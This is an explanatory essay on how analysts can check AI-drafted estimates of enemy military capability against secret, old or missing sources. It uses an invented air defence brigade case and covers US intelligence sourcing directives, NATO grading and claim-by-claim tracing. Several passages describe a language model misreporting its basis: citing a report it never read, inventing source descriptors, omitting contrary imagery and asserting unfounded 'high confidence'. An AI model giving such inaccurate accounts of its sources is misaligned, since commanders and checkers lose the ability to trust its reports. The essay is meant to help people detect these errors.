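# Checking AI-drafted estimates of enemy military capability when the sources are secret, old or unavailable

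## What an enemy capability estimate rests on, and what checking it means

A capability estimate is a judgment of what an enemy force can do, such as how many aircraft it can fly in a day or how long a brigade can hold a river line. Intelligence staffs write these estimates for commanders, who use them to decide which forces to send, where to send them and how to use them. The estimates rest on agent reports, intercepted communications, imagery and database records. Most of this reporting is secret, some of it is old, and on some questions there is none.

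Language models, which are programs trained on very large bodies of text to generate more of it, now draft some of these estimates. A model can turn a pile of reports into a page of clean prose in seconds. A checker then has to decide whether a commander can rely on that page. The job is much like an auditor's, except that the checker may not have permission to read the evidence, whereas an auditor can usually demand to see the books.

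### Order of battle and capability

An estimate is based on the order of battle, a record of an enemy force's units and their strength, equipment, location and command structure. The U.S. Army's *ATP 2-01.3*, a 2019 manual on studying the enemy and the ground before an operation, takes a very similar definition from joint doctrine. It adds that soldiers at the tactical level often use the phrase for a longer list of "threat characteristics" that includes composition, disposition, strength, combat effectiveness, doctrine, supply, electronic data and the personalities of commanders.

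Several items on that list matter a good deal to a checker. Composition is how a force is organised and equipped. The Army uses the term for a specific unit, not a type of unit, so what air defence brigades generally have doesn't establish what a particular brigade has. Disposition is where the force is and where it is moving. Strength covers people, weapons and equipment, and analysts determine it by comparing what a unit should have under its own doctrine with what it has on hand. If a file gives only one of those two figures, the reader has to guess which it is.

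An estimate has to go further than a count. According to the U.S. Army manual, combat effectiveness depends on losses, replacements, experience and morale, and large numbers do not guarantee it. In one of the manual's examples, an enemy has all its tanks but is short of armour-piercing rounds for their 120-millimetre guns, so the force is much weaker than the tank count suggests. For air defence, the manual tells analysts to ask about the missile's range and altitude, how portable the system is and how it acquires targets. A staff needs this kind of information to judge which courses of action are open to the enemy, such as attacking, defending, reinforcing or withdrawing.

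Capability is also distinct from intent. The Army counts an actor as a threat when it has both, and each requires a different kind of evidence. A satellite photograph can show a launcher, for example, but not whether the enemy has decided to fire it. However, a peacetime change in strength may be a sign of a change in intention, so an error in the count can carry over into a judgment about what the enemy means to do. An estimate that is too low exposes the force to surprise, while the manual warns that one that is too high leads the staff to plan against capabilities that do not exist.

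### A fictional example: the 7th Air Defence Brigade

The following case is invented. A language model has drafted an estimate of an enemy air defence brigade, and the draft reads: "The 7th Air Defence Brigade has 24 launchers, of which 18 to 20 are operational. We have high confidence in this judgment." It has four sources:

- **A**, a database record of 24 launchers, which an analyst last reviewed six years ago;
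- **B**, an agent report 14 months old, in a compartment (a restricted body of intelligence) closed to the checker;
- **C**, imagery five months old, showing 16 launchers;
- **D**, a report 12 months old from a partner country's intelligence service, which agrees with B.

The two-sentence draft makes three claims. The figure of 24 concerns strength. The range of 18 to 20 concerns how many launchers work, which is a matter of effectiveness and requires different evidence. "High confidence" describes how well founded the other two claims are. The draft doesn't tie any claim to a source, and the most recent source has the lowest count. A commander who wants to fly aircraft past this brigade needs a judgment of what it could shoot down. That judgment would start from these numbers and from facts about missiles, radars and crews that the draft leaves out.

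### From collection to the commander

An estimate of the number of launchers in such a brigade begins with a question someone wants answered. Collection managers match the available means of collection to the information the operation needs (Congressional Research Service, 2025). An agent may then tell a handler how many launchers stood in a depot. An intercepted message may contain a request for spare parts. A satellite may photograph the garrison, and an image analyst counts the vehicles, increasingly with the help of software. Bredenkamp (2026), the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, testified to a House subcommittee that analysts there use computer vision to detect objects automatically. She expects the volume of data the agency takes in to more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

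Each of these streams goes first to specialists in that kind of source. According to the U.S. Army's manual on intelligence analysis, *ATP 2-33.4* (2020), the specialists pass their results to an all-source cell, which compares them with other reporting and existing intelligence, combines them, and updates the shared picture of the enemy. The manual also calls for constant communication in the other direction, so that all-source analysts can ask the collectors questions. A commander may sometimes act on a single uncorroborated human-source report, but the Army warns of "significant risk" in doing so at the tactical level.

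The figure then goes into a database. In the US, this is the Modernized Integrated Database, which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has been preparing to replace, according to AFCEA's *DIA Poised to Release Next MARS Program Product*. An analyst then uses the figure in a finished product, under directives that govern how the product must describe its sources. The commander's intelligence officer takes the figure from that product and puts it in a briefing or a written estimate.

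Information can be lost at every handover. The agent may have said "about twenty, I was told", the report may have kept the number and noted that it was hearsay, and the database may have had a field only for the number. The U.S. Army wants analysts to separate confirmed facts clearly from their own assessments, and it concedes that they will never have all the information they need. A bare figure in a table no longer shows whether it began as a confirmed fact or an assessment.

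### Who may read the reporting

Classification levels grade information by the harm its disclosure could cause. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 set three levels: Confidential for information whose release could damage national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. A person's clearance sets the highest level they may read. Governments also keep separate computer networks for different levels, so a draft on one network may depend on records held on another. DIA's manager for the new database told AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, that moving data between security domains in near-real time remained a challenge for the whole defence and intelligence community.

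A compartment is open only to people whom its managers have specifically admitted, whatever their general clearance. The United States runs separate compartmented systems for human sources, signals intelligence and satellite imagery. Access is restricted this way because a report's content can reveal its source. If only five officers in the 7th Brigade knew how many launchers were in working order on a certain day, anyone who saw that number in a report could narrow the source down to those five, which would put the source in danger. The checker in the example may therefore hold a Top Secret clearance and still be unable to open B.

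Need to know is decided separately for each piece of information. Under the same executive order, a person with the right clearance must also need the information to carry out an authorised government task, and somebody has to decide whether they do. People can disagree over this judgment. A checker would say that nobody can vouch for a number without reading the report behind it, but the office that runs the agent might answer that the checker needs only the conclusion.

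Under originator control, the agency that produced the information decides who else may receive it. The 2009 order lets one US agency pass another's classified material to a third by default, provided the recipient meets the conditions for access. The originator can override that default by marking the document, after which every further release needs its consent. A colleague who can read B therefore cannot forward it to the checker, or paste a paragraph of it into the estimate, without that consent. Governments commonly attach a similar condition to material they share with each other, which may matter for D.

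### How a language model drafts the estimate

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes how probable each possible next token is given all the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. For intelligence work, developers usually add retrieval, which fetches documents or records for the model to draw on. When an analyst types a request, software searches the stores it is connected to and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input with the request, and the model drafts from both. DIA is building such a system. GovCIO Media reported in 2026 that the agency's planned platform would query language models, retrieved internal documents and some older datasets, and combine the results for analysts.

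The content of the draft can come from retrieval, training data or inference. In retrieval, the search finds record A and the model copies the 24 from it. If public handbooks in the training data give 24 launchers as the normal equipment of such a brigade, the model can also write "24" with no record in front of it. The number then describes a type of unit, though the reader expects a fact about the 7th. In inference, the model could apply a readiness rate of between three quarters and five sixths to the 24, which gives the draft's range of 18 to 20. That rate might be a reasonable guess for equipment of this class, but the same range might equally have come from the agent report.

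Claims that a model read, remembered or inferred look alike on the page. A human analyst also mixes reading, memory and reasoning, but a checker can ask the analyst which was which and will often get a usable answer. A model asked the same question generates more text, which also needs checking. A second run may also differ from the first. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) found that Microsoft's Copilot summarised a mission report well, but its suggestions changed for no apparent reason when they repeated a conversation on another day. They were using GPT-4 Turbo, which later models have far surpassed, but variation between runs is still normal wherever the software picks tokens partly at random.

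These tools are now very widely used. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, opened in December 2025. By late June 2026, more than 1.6 million people in the department had tried it, according to its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO 2026), out of a workforce of about 3 million (Fortune 2026). In September the platform had over 2 million users in a single week (Graham 2026), and Harper (2026) reported about half a million "power users". These numbers are a poor guide to intelligence work, though, because at launch GenAI.mil ran on the unclassified network and could handle nothing more sensitive than controlled unclassified information, according to Joint Base San Antonio.

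Classified use of AI is harder to count. DIA has had its own classified chatbot, ChatDIA, since autumn 2025, and ExecutiveGov reported that the agency also intends to put AI agents on its classified systems. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards, and that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes that report as possibly the first with no human involvement. That claim is doubtful, or at least depends on what counts as a report, because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was already labelling some products "100 percent machine-generated" under its previous director, as Breaking Defense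 reported.

Officials regularly say that people stay in charge. DIA's chief AI officer, Major General Robert Kinney, told War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, that the tools support analysts and do not replace them. Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the National Security Agency, said in August 2026 that a human would always have to "double-, triple-check" the models' output, according to ExecutiveGov. He was talking about compliance with the law, though, and a legal review will not catch a wrong count of launchers.

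### Two checks and what they cost

Checking a draft involves a fidelity check, which tests whether the draft matches its source, and a truth check, which tests whether the source is right. The results are independent. The 24 in the draft matches record A, so it passes the fidelity check, but it may still be wrong if the brigade has lost or gained launchers in the past six years. A model could also misread a source and arrive at the correct number by luck. It makes sense to test fidelity first, because confirming a report is wasted effort if the draft has misquoted it.

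A summary is easier to check than an enemy estimate when the checker holds its inputs. For example, a model might summarise a friendly brigade's maintenance returns and write that 19 of its 24 launchers are serviceable. The checker can find that line in the return in perhaps a minute. If the return itself looks odd, the checker can telephone the workshop or go and inspect the vehicles. Both checks are easy, and the second has a definite end.

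For the enemy brigade, the effort of checking depends on the source. The checker can open A and compare the numbers as quickly as in the friendly case. C is nearly as easy if somebody trained to read the image is available. For B, the checker cannot do even the fidelity check without getting access to the compartment. The alternatives are to find a colleague inside it who will do the comparison, or to rely on whatever description of the report its owners will release. Any of these may take days and depend on another agency's goodwill. D's agreement with B is also of little help to a checker who cannot read B.

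Drafting by machine makes this worse because checking then takes far longer than writing. If an estimate contains 60 figures and an experienced checker needs 20 minutes to trace each one, the tracing takes 20 hours for a text that the model wrote in less than a minute. Checking whether the sources are correct takes further time. An analyst who wrote the estimate by hand would have done much of that reading while writing.

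Checking whether the estimate is true is harder still, because the checker can't ask the enemy. The checker can look for other reporting or ask for new collection, but that request competes with every other demand on the same satellites and agents, and the answer may arrive after the commander has had to decide. The enemy also tries to mislead observers. The U.S. Army names camouflage and deception among the things that all-source analysis has to overcome, and a crew can drive a launcher into a shed or imitate one with a decoy. A new satellite pass over the garrison might show 16 launchers again, or 22, but it would not show how many of them can fire.

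## What the analytic standards require a draft to show about its sources

A checker needs to know what a draft should contain before tracing any figure in it. In the United States, the rules come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies and issues Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs). ICD 203 covers analysis in general, ICD 206 covers how to show sources, and ICD 505 covers AI. The first two date from 2015. Much of the difficulty with machine drafts arises because ODNI wrote those two for analysts who knew where their own sentences came from.

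### The nine tradecraft standards

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of ICD 203, tells analysts to be objective, independent of political considerations and timely, and to use all available sources. It also sets nine "tradecraft standards", tradecraft being the intelligence word for method. An analytic product should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods;
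2. express and explain its uncertainties, using set terms for likelihood;
3. keep underlying information apart from assumptions and judgments;
4. analyse alternatives;
5. be relevant to its customers and address implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how its judgments differ from earlier ones, or that they haven't changed;
8. make accurate judgments;
9. use visual information where appropriate.

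The draft on the 7th Air Defence Brigade breaks several of these standards in two sentences. The figure of 24 launchers comes from a record and the range of 18 to 20 is a judgment, but the draft states both as fact. If the range came from an assumed readiness rate, ODNI wants the draft to state that assumption and explain how the judgment would change if it were wrong. The sixth standard calls for significant contrary information, but the draft leaves out the image that shows only 16 launchers. Under the fourth, the drafter should also have considered why the image shows fewer. Some launchers may have been under cover or away on exercise, or the brigade may have lost them.

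Part of accuracy, ODNI's eighth standard, is that the customer should receive the message the analyst meant to send. An AI draft has no such message until an analyst has read and adopted it.

Analysts may apply the standards in proportion to a product's purpose, sources, deadline and customers. A two-line answer to an urgent question doesn't need a section on alternative hypotheses, so a checker shouldn't fail it for lacking one. Sourcing is harder to waive because nobody can test the rest of the draft without it.

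Under the first standard, which covers sourcing, a product should identify the sources and methods behind its judgments and describe what affects the quality of those sources. ODNI's list of such factors includes accuracy, completeness, age, possible deception by the enemy, technical aspects of collection, and a source's access, motivation, bias and expertise. "Methods" presumably includes multiplying a readiness rate by 24 and using a language model to select passages. ICD 203 refers analysts to ICD 206 for sourcing procedures.

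### Four ways of showing a source

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) is meant to let readers judge the sources behind an analysis and find them. Analysts have four tools for this.

A source reference citation is a numbered endnote. The analyst must add one whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific aspect of the analysis depends on a source. ODNI counts judgments, estimates, alternative views and confidence levels as specific aspects. The brigade draft would therefore need at least one endnote for the figure of 24 and one for the figure of 18 to 20, and another for "high confidence" if it depends on a particular report.

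Each endnote has up to nine elements:

- the classification of the endnote itself;
- the originator, author or owner of the information;
- an identifier that leads to exactly one source;
- the title;
- the date of issue, publication or posting;
- a page number, where there is one;
- the classification of the information taken from the source;
- the classification of the whole source;
- a source descriptor, unless it stands in the main text.

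The date in that list is the date of issue, so even a complete endnote may not tell the reader when anyone last counted the launchers.

Analysts should also cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. If last year's estimate repeated a number from record A, the endnote should cite record A. A search tool can make this harder by ranking a finished summary above the record it is based on when the summary's wording is closer to the question.

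An appended reference citation is optional. It covers background material that doesn't affect any specific part of the analysis, and it comes after the endnotes with a short explanation of why it is included. Analysts may not use these citations solely to show how much they looked at. This rule matters for drafting software, which could easily attach all 40 documents its search returned, making the list look thorough but leaving the checker unable to tell which four mattered.

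A source descriptor briefly describes what affects one source's quality or credibility. Analysts must supply one when these factors matter to a specific judgment, or when the information is much older than the publication it appears in. The second condition applies to any database export that puts a recent date on an old count. The descriptor goes in the main text if possible and otherwise in the endnote.

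For intelligence and diplomatic reports, the analyst must take the descriptor from the source document, and must flag and explain any substantial change to it. Analysts may write their own descriptor only for public information that did not come through an agency's open-source report. If a model was never given B's descriptor and writes "a reliable source with good access" because intelligence reports often contain such phrases, the draft breaks this rule even if the phrase is true.

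The analyst uses the source summary statement to describe the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, which ones matter most to the key judgments, and which corroborate or conflict with each other. ODNI "strongly encouraged" these statements but did not require them, and considers them more important as the product and its sources grow more complex. The summary statement is probably the most useful of the four for a checker, because it is the only one that puts A's 24 next to C's 16.

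### What the exceptions allow

Under Section D.4 of ICD 206, analysts can leave elements out of an endnote so that it is no more highly classified than the text above it, but the remaining elements must let an authorised person search for and find the source. Analysts can cut the endnote down to the unclassified identifier that agencies give their documents. Copies for readers with lower clearances should keep their sourcing, except where it has to be shortened or removed, and analysts remove all of it before public release. A tearline, the version for wider release, comes after the endnotes of the full report.

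Under D.4, the endnote for agent report B might contain only an identifier that means nothing to the checker. Even though B is sensitive, the section doesn't let the drafter omit the citation from the full product. A missing endnote is therefore a fault in the draft, but an endnote reduced to an identifier is not.

Section D.7 lets an agency ask ODNI to exempt a whole type of product from specific provisions. The request must be in writing and describe the mission-critical circumstances that will consistently prevent compliance. An analyst in a hurry cannot claim this exemption for one estimate, and it would be hard to justify for an office whose drafting tool doesn't produce citations.

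Under section D.8, an agency can release a product without full sourcing when a crisis or a fast-moving operation makes full sourcing impossible. The agency must then reissue the product with all its sources as soon as feasible and within 30 days. An estimate for a commander planning a flight past the 7th Brigade tomorrow may therefore have incomplete sourcing and still comply with the rule, and the checker can ask for the reissue date.

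ODNI also requires agencies to keep a record, usually for at least a year, of any cited source that changes or disappears. The 2015 examples include a phone call between analysts and the transcript of a chat session. An exchange with a language model is also this kind of source, so if an estimate cites a model's output, the office should have saved it.

### NATO's letters and numbers

NATO forces grade reports with a letter and a number. The letter rates the source's reliability, based mainly on its record, and the number rates the credibility of the particular piece of information. These letters are unrelated to the labels A to D in the brigade example.

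| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Graders should decide the letter and the number separately. A good agent's rumour might be graded B4, and a known liar's report would be E1 if three photographs confirmed it. F and 6 mean that the grader has no basis for a rating, as with an agent's first report, so they are not the worst grades even though they are at the bottom of the table.

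The code fits in a database field, so it is more likely than a paragraph to be passed on at each handover, but it leaves out the reasons for the grade. If the agent report on the launchers is graded C3, the checker learns that the source is fairly reliable and the information possibly true, but not whether the agent counted the launchers or heard the number from a driver. "Usually" and "fairly" have no percentages attached, so two graders can reasonably differ. A grade of 1 requires the confirming source to be independent, and it is still unclear whether the partner's report in the example is.

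ICD 203 and ICD 206 call for a written description of a source where NATO uses a letter-and-number code. If a partner's report has a grade, an American analyst can keep it but still needs a descriptor that gives the factors behind the grade, taken from the partner's document. Language models can easily reproduce the code, so a "B2" in a machine draft can't be relied on until somebody has found the same grade on the report.

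### Citing an AI system

In December 2024 ODNI issued Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01, which applies ICD 206 to public information, commercial information and open-source intelligence. Federal News Network reported that it also covers services that use AI. According to Pangea Research, which wrote its account of the standard for analysts outside government, the 2017 version did not mention AI. The 2024 version requires analysts to cite AI tools in enough detail for a reader to see what the tool contributed and how far to trust it.

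For a generative model, Pangea Research considers the model version, the prompt and any system-level instructions important, since changing any of them can change the output. For software that finds objects in images, it considers the training data, the accuracy rate and the analyst-set confidence threshold important. When a commercial provider resells someone else's data, the citation should also name the original owner and describe any changes the provider made.

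Babel Street, a company that sells open-source intelligence software, reproduces a sample descriptor from the standard. The sample names a fictional platform and includes the prompt, which asks for a report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. It doesn't give the model version or record whether anybody opened the *National Geographic* articles, so an analyst could follow its form exactly and still pass on invented references.

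ICS 206-01 has limited bearing on the brigade estimate, because all four of the estimate's sources appear to be government holdings. It would matter if the model had taken the figure of 24 from a public handbook in its training data. The claim would then rest on public information obtained through an AI tool, which is the situation the standard addresses, and an endnote citing record A would hide that origin. Jason Barrett, who leads the agencies' open-source work, called the standard "the first of several updates" that the guidance would need, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*.

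ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, applies to classified work as well. Several of its provisions help a checker:

- Agency staff remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI, and must be able to challenge and reject what the AI produces.
- Recipients must learn, for instance from a watermark, that AI produced or substantially influenced what they are reading, unless operational or security reasons prevent it.
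- Agencies must keep data traceable between an AI system's inputs and its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable".
- Where relevant, agencies must design and deploy AI so that staff can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206.
- AI systems must be auditable, and agencies must audit them periodically.

The traceability rule gives the checker grounds to ask for the retrieval log, which lists the passages the software gave the model, though the word "practicable" means the request could be refused. The log can show that record A was in the input, but not that the model took the figure 24 from there rather than from its training data.

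A draft's classification can also help show whether the model read a source. If an AI system could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output takes the highest classification and the tightest markings of all that data, unless established guidance warrants something else. If the model had read B, the agent report, its draft would normally carry the markings of B's compartment, and the checker in the example could not open it. Since the checker can open it, the model may have worked only from somebody's summary of B, or the agency may have judged that the system could not reveal B or applied different markings under existing guidance. The checker should ask which it was, because if the model saw only a summary, the draft's claim to rest on B is second-hand.

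### Whom the rules bind, and whether they are current

ICD 203 binds the US intelligence community as the National Security Act defines it, including DIA and the intelligence arms of the military services. ICD 206 is narrower and applies to types of product that agencies have nominated for a central list. By definition, these products go to readers outside the agency that made them. A later directive, ICD 208 of 2017, suggests wider coverage because it requires "all analytic products" to use proper sourcing in accordance with ICD 206.

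Whether these rules cover a military staff estimate depends on who wrote it and who receives it. If DIA writes an estimate of the 7th Brigade for a command overseas, ICD 203 applies, and so does ICD 206 if that type of product is on the list. If a field brigade's own intelligence section writes one for its own commander, ICD 206 probably doesn't apply. ICD 203 may apply, depending on whether the section counts as part of the Army's intelligence arm, which the directive doesn't specify. ODNI expected some covered products to reach troops in the field, since it gives unit-level military operations as an example of when the 30-day rule may be needed. Allied staffs follow their own national rules and NATO's.

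A commander can demand the same sourcing from a staff even when no directive requires it. Some of the work is often already done, because the figure may have come from an agency product, and agencies must keep the fully sourced version of each covered product as the document of record. The checker can ask for that version, or at least its identifier.

ICD 505 excludes AI that a parent department supplies, but only if the use has no intelligence purpose and the AI is not on the intelligence agencies' networks. The exclusion would not apply to an analyst in a service's intelligence arm who drafts an enemy estimate on a Pentagon-wide platform, because the analyst is using it for intelligence.

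There is no public sign that ODNI revised ICD 203 or ICD 206 in 2025 or 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, dates both to January 2015. This is only weak evidence that neither has changed since, because the list omits known amendments to ICD 203, which reorganised the office that hears complaints about biased analysis and introduced yearly training. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, the official list on an archived website, includes both directives under a notice that the agencies' policies are under review. A checker in government should look up the current text on an internal network.

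After the presidential orders of 20 January 2025, ODNI removed the role of its diversity office from ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence*. The provisions on labelling, traceability and analytic standards are the same as in the original version, signed on 17 January.

### Citations that exist and citations that support the claim

Most of an endnote consists of fields already in the record, such as the identifier, date and classification. Ordinary software can copy these more reliably than a language model can write them, and it can copy a descriptor too. An endnote can therefore easily comply with the standards in form, so a checker learns very little from seeing that it does. To find out whether the claim complies in substance, somebody has to read the cited source and check that the claim is faithful to it.

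Suppose the model revises its draft and adds two endnotes, one to record A after "24 launchers" and one to image C after "18 to 20 are operational". Both endnotes are complete and lead to real sources, so a reviewer who only counts endnotes would pass the draft. But record A supports only the statement that a database listed 24 launchers when an analyst last reviewed it six years ago, which is weaker than the draft's "has 24 launchers". Image C doesn't support its claim at all, since it shows 16 launchers and cannot show whether any of them work.

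*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined the standards early in this change. The tools it listed, in use or in development, were for recognising images, translating, detecting insider threats, sorting tips to the FBI and searching open sources. Such tools find and sort material for an analyst who then writes, so the old assumption about authors still largely held. Drafting estimates is a harder case. The US Air Force has listed how to measure compliance with the standards as an open research question, so a checker should be wary of any tool that comes with a compliance score.

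*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), the most recent broad review, covers 74 studies. It distinguishes drafting a report, which language models can do, from producing verified intelligence. Under its standard, verified intelligence must have a traceable source for every claim, calibrated confidence levels, visible disagreements between sources, and an analyst's review for errors and planted material. The review found no study that showed a system meeting this standard in full.

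Of the systems Palmieri and colleagues reviewed, only one had a measured rate of fabricated or unsupported claims in its finished output. That system, a retrieval system by Allam that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a rate of 4 percent, and 96 percent of its citations were accurate. At that accuracy, an estimate with 60 cited figures would contain two or three bad citations, with nothing on the page to mark them. The test used a private, curated collection of documents, which Palmieri and colleagues consider favourable conditions. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and current models are far more capable.

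The survey doesn't prove that a machine draft can't comply. It uses its own standard, which only partly overlaps with ICD 203 and ICD 206. No model could meet that standard alone, because it includes review by an analyst. The studies it covers concern open-source and cyber work, and intelligence agencies seldom publish tests of their classified systems. But the finding means that checkers have no published result that would let them skip opening the sources. A machine draft can comply fully in form as soon as it is written, but no one can know whether it complies in substance until a person has compared its claims with the reports.

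### A source summary statement for the 7th Brigade

A model asked to add a source summary to its draft might write: "This assessment draws on multiple independent sources, including human reporting and recent imagery, which corroborate one another." The summary covers the right topics in the right tone, but the imagery conflicts with the draft's total, and nobody has established that the sources are independent.

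An honest statement, written with what the checker knows at this stage, could read as follows:

> This estimate has four sources, and they conflict on the number of launchers. The total of 24 comes from a database record (A) that an analyst last reviewed six years ago; the count itself may be older. The most recent source, imagery from five months ago (C), shows 16 launchers. Imagery can miss launchers that are under cover or elsewhere, and it cannot show whether a launcher works. A human-source report from 14 months ago (B) and a partner-service report from 12 months ago (D) agree, but we do not treat them as corroborating each other because we have not read B or established that D is independent of it. We have not traced the range of 18 to 20 operational launchers to any source. A and C matter most to the total. No air defence specialist has reviewed this estimate.

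The statement meets ICD 206's requirements for a source summary, and the two sentences it describes now look much weaker. It would still need a security review before release, since even the words "human-source report" and the age of B might reveal more than B's owner allows. The sentence on the operational range needs the most work. ODNI requires an endnote wherever an estimate depends on a source, so the drafter must now find a source for the range of 18 to 20, present it as a judgment and state its assumptions, or remove it.

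## Tracing each claim in the draft to its source

Suppose the drafting office responds to the checker's complaint by adding endnotes to the brigade estimate. It cites record A for "24 launchers" and agent report B for "18 to 20 are operational", but leaves "high confidence" uncited. The checker now has to do a fidelity check, which tests whether A and B contain what the draft attributes to them. Each claim has to be checked separately, because the sources can support one part of a sentence and not another.

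### Splitting the draft into claims

Here, a claim is the smallest statement that could be true or false on its own. The draft's first sentence contains at least four. It implies that there is a record of 24 launchers for the 7th Brigade, that the brigade has 24 now, that 18 to 20 launchers work, and that those 18 to 20 are among the 24. The last claim is easy to miss because it is made only by the words "of which". If A counts every type of launcher and B's agent counted only the newest type, both numbers could be right and the sentence would still be wrong.

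Splitting also keeps a well-cited claim from making the one next to it look supported. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, includes citation-checking instructions that classify support as partial if a source supports only one component of a claim. A citation attached to a passage may support each assertion in it, but the reader can't assume that it supports them all.

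The checker doesn't need to trace every sentence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) presents a method for locating citation mistakes in AI research systems, and its first step is to discard sentences that don't need a citation. In an enemy estimate, the checker can skip a line explaining what a launcher is, but should trace every judgment and anything that includes a number, date, place or unit.

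A checker who doesn't have time to trace every claim should start with the ones the decision depends on. A commander planning a flight past the 7th Brigade needs the number of working launchers more than the total. Tracing a few claims at random is a poor substitute. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* samples up to ten sentences per agent for each test question, which is a sensible way to estimate how often a system goes wrong, but sampling can't show that a particular document is free of errors. If three of an estimate's 60 citations are bad and the checker traces ten at random, there is a 57 percent chance of finding none of the bad ones.

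### Finding the passage and comparing it

The checker opens the cited source and finds the exact line or database field that the claim depends on. This can be harder than judging what the line means. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines misattributed numbers in papers written by AI research agents, whose experiments produce thousands of machine-written result entries. Many entries contain the same value for different quantities, so the main difficulty is working out which entry a number refers to. The same problem arises in an order-of-battle database, where a search for "24" might find the 7th Brigade's launchers, its spare missiles or the 9th Brigade's launchers.

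The checker then compares the claim with the passage on each of these points:

- the unit and the type of equipment;
- the number, and what it is a share of (18 working out of 20 inspected is different from 18 out of 24);
- the date;
- hedges, such as "about", "up to" or "according to a driver";
- conditions, such as a count made during an exercise.

Two passages can give different numbers without contradicting each other. Under *CompareDR*'s instructions to checkers, a difference in operating conditions doesn't establish a contradiction. An image of the garrison and a count of the whole brigade could both be accurate on the same day if some launchers were away.

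The checker also has to look at sources the draft doesn't cite. Image C, which shows 16 launchers, isn't in the endnotes, so a checker who followed only those would miss it. To help find out why it wasn't cited, the checker can look for it in the retrieval log. If C is in the log, the model received it and left it out, and the drafter needs to rewrite the estimate. If C isn't there, the search missed it, and other estimates that used the same search may have the same gap.

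### Sorting the claims

After the comparison, each claim goes into one of four groups:

- **Supported**: the cited passage contains the claim, with the same number, date and hedges.
- **Unsupported**: the checker has read the cited source and it doesn't contain the claim, or it contradicts it, or there is no source at all.
- **Inferred**: no source contains the claim, but somebody derived it from things that sources do contain. The draft should then give the premises and the reasoning.
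- **Impossible to open**: a source is cited, but the checker can't read it.

If a claim seems to fit two groups, it usually needs splitting again. The brigade draft sorts as follows.

| Claim | Cited source | Result of the comparison | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record lists 24 launchers for the 7th Brigade | A | Same unit and number | Supported |
| The brigade has 24 launchers now | A | Last reviewed six years ago; C shows 16 | Unsupported |
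| 18 to 20 launchers work | B | The checker cannot read B | Impossible to open |
| The working launchers are among the 24 | None | Holds only if A and B count the same equipment | Inferred |
| Confidence is high | None | The draft gives no reasons | Unsupported |

It would be a mistake to count the third claim as unsupported, or to pass it because B is a real report. *CompareDR* specifies that failing to obtain a source is not a contradiction. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, reports a separate rate for claims whose links are too general, keep changing or won't open. Separating the two helps because many unsupported claims point to a problem with the drafting, while many inaccessible sources may only mean that the checker lacks the right clearances.

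If partner report D contains the range of 18 to 20, the drafter could cite D for it, and the checker could compare the draft with D if the partner's conditions allow. That would still leave the citation to B untested, but B's owner or somebody else with access to it may be able to confirm what it contains.

The checker can at least look in the retrieval log to see whether the model received B. If the log doesn't list B or a summary of it, the model had no basis for citing it. An office that runs its own drafting system can also change the 24 to 36 in a test copy of record A, leave everything else alone and generate the draft several times. If the range moves to 27 to 30, the model is probably applying a readiness rate of three quarters to five sixths, and the citation to B is false. If the range stays at 18 to 20, it more likely comes from a document in the input. To test where the total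 came from, the office can remove A altogether. If the model still writes "24" and no other document in its input contains that number, it could have taken the number from training data. Output varies between runs, so a single result isn't conclusive.

### Typical errors

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to sources that don't exist from citations to real sources that don't contain the claim. Inside an agency, ordinary software can catch the first kind by looking up the document's identifier.

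Models also turn vague words into numbers. An agent might report that "most" of the launchers were running, and the draft gives "18 to 20". If there are 24 launchers, that range is a fair reading of "most", but so is 14 to 22. The commander can't tell from the draft that the agent never gave a number. The checker should look for the figure in the source. If the source has only a word, the range is an inference and the draft should quote the word.

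A draft can leave out contrary evidence even when all its citations are good. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit method for AI research systems, calculates citation accuracy as the share of a text's citations that support their statements, which is 4 out of 7 in its worked example. Citation thoroughness is the number of accurate citations divided by all the supporting links the text could have made, or 4 out of 10. Neither ratio falls if a draft on the 7th Brigade ignores C, because C doesn't support the total of 24. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research software should link every key claim to specific evidence and show contradictions instead of smoothing them over. Such a tool would show a checker the 16 next to the 24.

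The hardest error to spot by reading the draft is a figure that the model took from its training data but cited to a report. Suppose the model recalls a handbook figure for this type of brigade and cites record A, which gives the same figure, perhaps because an analyst once copied it from the handbook. The citation passes the fidelity check even though the model never used record A. This claim still matches its source, but when the model does the same for a brigade that differs from the handbook, the citation will be false.

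### Two studies of real threat reports

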